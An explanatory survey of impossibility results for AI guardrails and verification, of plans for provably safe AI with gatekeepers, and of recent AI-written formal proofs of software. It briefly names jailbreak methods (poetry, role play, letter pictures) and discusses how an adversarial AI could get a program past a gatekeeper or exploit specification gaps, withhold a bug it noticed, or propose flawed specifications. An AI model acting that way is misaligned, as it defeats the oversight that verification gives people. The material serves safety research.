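Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from answering forbidden prompts. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. NIST described the proof as an extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI.

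Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. The theorem is that for every such checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never confirm. The statement used in the proof is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", which means that x has no short description. The argument comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

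1. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a prompt x with a valid proof that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits, it outputs x.
2. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the whole program is therefore much shorter than n bits.
3. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output x, and the proof it had found would be wrong. A sound checker therefore never accepts such a proof, although the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

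This establishes that some facts about the length of programs are unprovable. But a filter can block a prompt without proving that it has no short description, so the theorem does not show that any prompt gets past the guardrails. Suppose a policy forbids exactly those prompts that contain the word "bomb". The theorem applies because there are infinitely many such prompts, yet a simple text search blocks all of them and allows every other prompt.

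Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. For these systems, a finite table could list every forbidden prompt, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though nobody could build the table.

Real policies are harder to enforce than a ban on one word because they concern meaning. Vassilev describes attackers who hide requests in poetry, role play or pictures made of letters. A request to explain how people break the encryption used by banks might come from a historian, a student or a thief. This evidence about language and existing filters is a good reason to doubt that any current set of guardrails is complete, but it isn't a consequence of the theorem. It is also enough to justify Vassilev's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

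### Pérez-Acle's theorem about rulebooks

Undecidability matters more directly when the filter has to judge programs. Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether to run them. The programming language can express any computation, and the programs have no time limit. The gatekeeper uses *rulebooks*, finite sets of rules that require evidence for every verdict, which another program must be able to check in finite time. The table shows whether a rulebook can be sound and still cover every program of the stated kind.

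| Requirement | All violations? | All compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

To show that a program violates the first requirement, it is enough to give the number of steps after which the violation occurs, since anyone can run the program that far. No rulebook covers all the compliant programs, because a program may run some computation and perform the forbidden operation only if that computation ends, which is the same reason as in Rice's theorem.

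Leaks of a secret are harder to establish. Suppose a program publishes 0 if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs a computation and publishes 0 only if the computation ends. The program leaks the secret exactly if the computation runs forever, and no kind of finite evidence can establish that for every computation that does.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook fails to classify as safe. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook classifies it as safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook would be wrong. Since the rulebook is sound, the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Anyone who knows the rulebook is sound can follow this argument and add the program to a larger rulebook, but the larger one will miss another safe program.

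A time limit makes every requirement decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than that. A program could run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted, as long as the prediction came before the limit. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs of this kind. Only the one that simulated the program for the full time was right. The other seven used shortcuts, such as stopping halfway or searching the code for the forbidden operation, and were wrong at every limit tried.

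Such programs are rare among random ones. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe programs of a given length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about accidental faults in short programs, but it is little evidence of how well testing would work against an AI system trying to get a program past the gatekeeper, which would not choose programs at random.

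These results are sound, but their practical consequence is modest. A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program correctly, because it can accept only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. Linux already does this for eBPF extensions, small programs that run inside the operating system's core.

### Gumbau Mezquita on finite machines and self-modification

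Melo and colleagues propose to avoid undecidability by building AI systems that always stop. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting verification to finite machines does not solve the problem. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Such a structure can describe a computer's memory and the steps of its run, so no algorithm can always decide whether a safety property holds on every possible finite machine.

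The impossibility result applies only to a method that must work for every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for any one machine, and it is also decidable for all machines up to a given size, because there are only finitely many. That is enough for a company that runs a model in a known data centre. Checking even one machine can require an enormous amount of computation, as Gumbau Mezquita also argues, but that is again a practical barrier.

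The second part of the paper covers systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its next version, and suppose Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property rather than to safety itself.

This does not show that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes that it does. Suppose a program is safe if its output always lies between 0 and 1, and Φ turns a program that outputs 1/k into one that outputs 1/(k + 1). If the first version outputs 1, the next ones output 1/2, 1/3 and so on. No two versions behave alike, yet one line of arithmetic proves that all of them are safe. The proof still holds if Φ meets the theorem's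 condition because it would turn a program that outputs 2/5 into one that outputs 7.

A designer can also restrict Φ, for example by accepting a new version only with a valid proof that it is safe. Φ then never makes a safe program unsafe, so the theorem does not apply. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this but notes that such restrictions reduce the capacity for self-improvement, because the system has to reject good changes that it cannot prove safe.

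The paper also argues that AI systems cannot solve the problem by supervising one another. A supervisor weaker than the system sees only part of its behaviour, and a supervisor that is strong enough needs a supervisor of its own. But the point about weaker supervisors holds only for those that judge by samples of behaviour. A proof checker reads a proof, which can cover infinitely many inputs, and it can be far simpler than the program that found the proof.

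### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues from complexity instead of undecidability. It considers an AI system that receives m bits and can compute any yes-or-no function of them. For any logical formula with m variables, such a system could act safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. It would then be perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true. Checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

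Yao states that the result also holds when some errors are acceptable, but the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, at which even one bad input among the 2ᵐ possible inputs is too many. For m = 100, that is less than one error in 10³⁰ inputs. Yao suggests that society will demand an error rate of about one in a billion, which is far higher. If inputs arrive at random, about 6.9 billion tests without a failure would establish such a rate with 99.9% confidence, and this number does not grow with m.

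Yao replies that average performance is the wrong standard, because a capable but misaligned system would seek out the rare cases where safety fails, and a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a strong argument for worst-case guarantees. Developers still face roughly the same difficulty as in verifying ReLU networks, where tools often succeed even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

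Another of Yao's theorems is that safe networks have *measure zero*, meaning that randomly chosen parameters would have zero probability of producing one. In the proof, Yao assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters, then claims that an arbitrarily small change can always make a safe network unsafe. The claim conflicts with the assumption, because if the margin is twice what is required, continuity guarantees that all sufficiently small changes leave it large enough.

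A tiny network shows the same thing. Let the output be wx + b for inputs x between 0 and 1, and call any output of 1 or more unsafe. If w and b both lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the output never exceeds 0.2. The safe parameters therefore include a square, not just isolated points. Safe networks may still be rare, but the theorem does not show that they are impossible to find.

### Building from proved parts

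Yao lists safety by construction as one possible way forward, and Melo and colleagues develop this idea. They start with components that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if two components always give outputs between 0 and 1, so do their average and their product. Repeating these operations produces infinitely many systems, all with the same guarantee. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the method doesn't require analysing arbitrary programs.

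Some trained networks fit this approach. The image classifiers described earlier whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs keep that property whatever parameter values training produces, although the constraint reduces their accuracy. Harmlessness is different because it is not a property of individual layers that is preserved from one layer to the next.

For other networks, Melo and colleagues propose a filter in which a *judge* program checks each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default answer that the judge is known to accept. This works for any trained network that always stops, and it guarantees that every answer the system returns passes the check. If a chatbot's default answer were "I can't help with that", returning it too often would make the chatbot safe but not very useful.

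Pérez-Acle's experiments give an idea of how many safe machines a cautious filter can reject. A rule that accepts only machines that don't contain the forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. On 483,641 short programs, a more careful analysis settled whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases, but it settled whether a program kept a secret in only 42.6% of the cases with known answers. How many acceptable programs a cautious filter rejects therefore depends heavily on the property being checked and on the quality of the analysis.

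The method also requires the system to stop. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that ends the run or a reward that falls over time until stopping is the best choice. The counter is more reliable, because training does not guarantee that a learned agent will maximise its reward. However, a counter may interrupt a long task before the agent finishes.

A system that always stops can be verified in principle, but verifying it may take too long to be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of possibilities closer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even at a trillion checks per second, 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38,000 years, so developers would still need a shorter proof than checking every possibility.

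The hardest part, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is defining the judge. An ordinary program can check a narrow rule, such as a limit on the size of a bank transfer. But the available judges of whether an output is "harmless" are themselves learned models, so the filter guarantees only that another network classified the output as harmless. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several, such as a large transfer split into ten small ones. To judge actions by their consequences, it would need a model of how the world responds to them.

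## 2023 to 2026: plans for provably safe AI, and AI that writes proofs

Two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, would base AI safety on mathematical models of the world and proofs about those models. At the time, writing long proofs was slow work for human experts. AI systems can now do much of this work, but so far they have mainly proved properties of software.

### No proof, no action

A more intelligent system can find harder proofs, but it cannot find a valid proof of a false statement. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their plan in *Provably safe systems* on this fact. The plan is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People could use such a system without trusting it, by demanding a proof that whatever it proposes meets a specification and checking that proof with a simple program on cheap, reliable hardware.

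The plan combines two technologies. *Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that it will meet a specification when it runs. *Provably compliant hardware* checks for compliance before it acts. For example, a graphics processor might run only programs that come with a valid proof. Manufacturers everywhere would have to adopt the standard, because otherwise a dangerous program could run on hardware that doesn't check for proofs.

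Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Under their plan, the design program would not produce the virus without a proof that it was harmless to people, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not take off. Any one of these barriers would stop the attack if it worked.

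Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI tools would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro call this view controversial. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but objects that it could not compete with generally capable AI and is no substitute for work on AI safety. The objection is serious because Tegmark and Omohundro note that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. Their plan depends on converting that ability into readable code without losing it.

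### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader family of approaches. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, and also Joseph Halpern, Clark Barrett and Christian Szegedy, whose work on model checking, Reluplex and adversarial examples appeared in earlier sections. A *guaranteed safe* system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

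- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what nobody knows for certain.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

Other formal guarantees also need a system description, a specification and a proof. The new ambition lies in the world model, which has to cover events outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

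| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | causal models that human experts have fully audited | none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | none | hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | everything people might want in every context |
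| Verifier | no quantitative guarantee | random testing that would eventually cover every input | a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at one of the top three of eleven levels. The lowest of those three uses tests that measure how much they have left uncovered. A proof too long to read is good enough if a simple program can check it.

In these designs, the AI system's outputs reach the world only through a *gatekeeper*, which releases an output only if the verifier approves it. The AI system can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands.

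### A gatekeeper for a power grid

Ammann mentions a neural network that keeps a power grid stable as an example of a system worth verifying. A much simplified version shows how the parts fit together. The grid's frequency is 50 hertz when supply matches demand, rises when there is too much power, and falls when there is too little. Every second, the network decides how much power a large battery should feed into the grid.

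The world model is one equation for the frequency f a second later:

f′ = f + 0.1(u + w)

Here u is the battery's output in gigawatts, which is negative while it charges, and w is the imbalance in the rest of the grid, which can take any value from −1 to 1 in the model. The specification requires the frequency always to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

The gatekeeper accepts a proposed u only if f′ stays within the limits for every allowed w. Suppose the frequency is now 50.3:

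| Proposed output u | Possible frequency a second later | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.25 to 50.45 | accept |
| 2 | 50.4 to 50.6 | reject |
| −3 | 49.9 to 50.1 | accept |

After a rejection, a simple backup controller sets u to −10(f − 50), which is −3 in this case. This brings the grid from any permitted frequency to within 0.1 hertz of 50, and it never needs more than 5 gigawatts. If the battery can deliver that much, there is always an acceptable action, so a grid that starts within the limits stays within them forever, whatever the neural network proposes.

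The proof is correct, but the model doesn't account for batteries running down. If the rest of the grid is short by one gigawatt for hours, the real battery will eventually be empty and the frequency will fall. Engineers could add the battery's charge to the model and have the gatekeeper protect a reserve. They would also have to assume a limit on how long a shortage can last, because no battery can cover an endless one.

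Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step takes a second, the guaranteed probability is about 92% for one day but only 7% for 30 days. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, ε would have to be about one in 30 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that by measurement.

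They suggest two ways to limit the damage. One is to approve a system only for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. The other is to monitor at run time and switch to a backup system when the world no longer matches the model. The backup needs its own model with weaker assumptions, or it may fail for the same reason.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

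*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that neither plan will produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and engineers have only approximate models of the physical world.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail. They proved nothing about the parachute, the atmosphere or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

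Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A reader replied to Dickson's essay that the proposals include much narrower checks. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, without simulating a body. This is a good answer to Dickson for known pathogens, but the list would not cover new ones. His objection applies fully to a more ambitious system that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, which would prove that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit.

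Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in three ways. First, they say a model can include its own uncertainty, as the grid model does with w. This can also work for uncertainty about what people will do. A robot's designers do not need to predict where a pedestrian will go if they allow for every movement at up to 2 metres per second. Suppose the robot needs one second and one metre to stop. If it starts braking while the person is more than three metres away, it will not hit them while it is moving. But the method fails when an action could lead to almost anything. A chatbot's reply could lead to harm if a reader reacted strangely enough, so a gatekeeper that allowed for every possible reaction would have to reject every reply.

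Their second answer is that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably. They argue that a world predictable enough for such plans is also predictable enough for a good world model. However, an attacker has to predict the outcome of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might propose.

The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge an explicit assumption, although the assumption may still be false.

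### Missing data

Even a perfect model needs data on the current state of the world. Dickson notes that Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 zettabytes, or more than a billion terabytes.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that a complete theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Researchers would have to infer those facts from observations and allow cautiously for what remains unknown.

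How much this matters depends on the specification. The grid's gatekeeper needs only a frequency measurement and a limit on the imbalance, not data on which kettles are on. But researchers studying how a drug affects the brain do not know which details they can safely ignore, so they cannot replace the missing data with a few limits.

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI itself would overcome such obstacles. Dickson replied that AI might well help with proofs but would probably not provide the models and data until it far surpassed human experts, which would be too late. Since then, AI has become very good at writing proofs. The successes described below concern computer code, for which exact models already exist, so they do not weaken the rest of Dickson's argument.

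### Does the proof describe this machine?

Dickson's last objection is that someone who receives a DNA synthesiser and a valid proof still has to find out whether the proof describes that particular machine. A manufacturing fault or a hidden circuit could make the machine differ from the one in the proof. The user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot inspect anything. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

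Dalrymple and colleagues presented proof certificates as something that rival companies or countries could check without trusting one another. But someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Dalrymple and colleagues address this partly with hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that it can no longer pass as genuine. Two years later, Ammann still listed the problem as open.

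Researchers have since made progress on the chatbot case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a 6.5 MB file that fixes the model's parameters. This takes about 39 minutes once per model.
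2. For each request, the provider runs the model and produces a cryptographic proof that the committed model generated the reply.
3. The user checks the proof against the commitment. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof takes up about 19 MB and the check takes about 17 seconds.

The method is designed to keep the parameters secret, so a company would not have to open its model to inspectors. An outside evaluator could test a committed model, and users could later confirm that they were getting the same one. The developers tried it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. That is far more than any neural network verifier can handle, but FlashProve's task is much easier because it checks one calculation instead of all possible ones.

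Producing these proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. A valid proof also shows only which model wrote a reply, and the reply may still be false or harmful. For physical machines such as DNA synthesisers, Dickson's objection remains largely unanswered.

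### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice was Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and directed at the British research agency ARIA. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running infrastructure, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to use such demonstrations to persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

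ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for an organisation to develop the specialised AI that the programme would need. Applications were due on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, Dalrymple wrote that the agency had stopped the selection because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple thought that many of the required abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money. The selection had also seemed more likely than not to end without a winner.

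Ammann, who took over as programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and help people check them. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

One candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the public internet. It had a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

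This is much less ambitious than the original goal. A verified firewall can stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, but it does not constrain what the system does elsewhere. However, a firewall can protect people without any international agreement, and its specification is far easier to write than a definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro had also recommended starting with computer security, where requirements such as "nobody gets in without valid credentials" are fairly easy to state.

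### Turning tests into theorems

Proofs about software used to take experts years, but AI systems have quickly changed this. They work well here because a proof checker rejects every faulty attempt, so an agent can make thousands of mistakes without harm. Organising the work can be harder than finding the individual steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude's first attempts at a Lean proof of the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. The agents succeeded with a shared platform that recorded how statements depended on each other, which helped them choose what to prove next.

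In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced the joint project with Theorem mentioned earlier, which produced proofs about compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. РБК-Україна reports that Claude turned these tests into formal specifications. For example, a fuzz test runs an image decoder on millions of files, while the corresponding theorem covers every file up to a certain size.

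That size is 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorems state that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that its results are right. An image decoder could therefore satisfy the specification while producing the wrong image.

The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody needs to, because the proof checker Rocq has verified them. Attempting the proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed. They included a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory, and a flaw in libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML files. Claude then fixed the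 bugs it had found and proved the corrected versions.

### The proof of Signal's code

Google DeepMind took on more demanding properties in November 2026 with AlphaProof Code, a system that coordinates AI agents that write specifications and proofs. The researchers applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

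The protocol's two most important parts are PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. If a thief copies the keys from a phone, earlier messages should remain secret, and later ones should become secret again once the thief has lost access. A program could fail to provide this secrecy without ever crashing, so proving that it never crashes would not be enough.

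The proof has two layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematics of the protocol. Another 5.3 million show that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, does what the specification requires. Because the researchers started from the compiled program, they did not have to trust the compiler. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, instead translate the source code of other cryptographic software into Lean and use AI systems to prove properties of the translation. Users of such a proof must also trust the translation and the compiler.

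People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of DeepMind's work, or one for every 250 lines of proof, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. These lines contain the specifications and describe how the processor and operating system behave. If the description of one instruction is wrong, the theorem may not apply to the real processor. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic components work as intended. Human experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

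The researchers tested whether the specifications were strong enough by putting two previously corrected bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a proof that the altered version was insecure. This is better evidence than a failure to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents had not searched long enough. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds.

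The four weeks are also hard to compare with earlier projects. Tom's Hardware mentions twenty years for seL4 and six for the compiler CompCert, but those figures count human experts' labour. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind built on earlier verification work by Signal and did not disclose the cost of its own. Even so, producing more than six million lines of checked proof in a few weeks is a large change.

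The proof covers only the app's encryption library. Every theorem about the library would still be true if somebody added code elsewhere in the app that copied each message before encryption.

### The code and its author

DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." Ammann likewise expects that as AI takes over proofs in general, people's trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to examine very carefully.

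This matters especially if the code's author may be unreliable, because such an author could exploit any gap in the specification. A program that provably sorts a list of names correctly might still send a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the specification forbids it.

If the specification is good, the motives of whoever wrote the program do not matter. A proof that a program sorts correctly is just as valid when a hostile model wrote both the program and the proof, provided the proof checker has no bug that the model can exploit. People can use the output of a system they do not trust because a much simpler program checks it, and this part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan already works.

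However, the checker cannot make the model helpful. A model could fail to report a bug it had noticed, or suggest a specification with an exploitable gap. Ammann acknowledges that AI's benefit in this work still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

The proofs also don't establish anything about the model's other behaviour. The theorems about image decoders and libsignal concern fixed programs with exact specifications. Nobody has proved comparable theorems about Claude and Gemini, the neural networks that wrote the proofs. A model that has produced a million lines of valid proof may still give a user dangerous advice or write a faulty program, and each new program needs its own proof.
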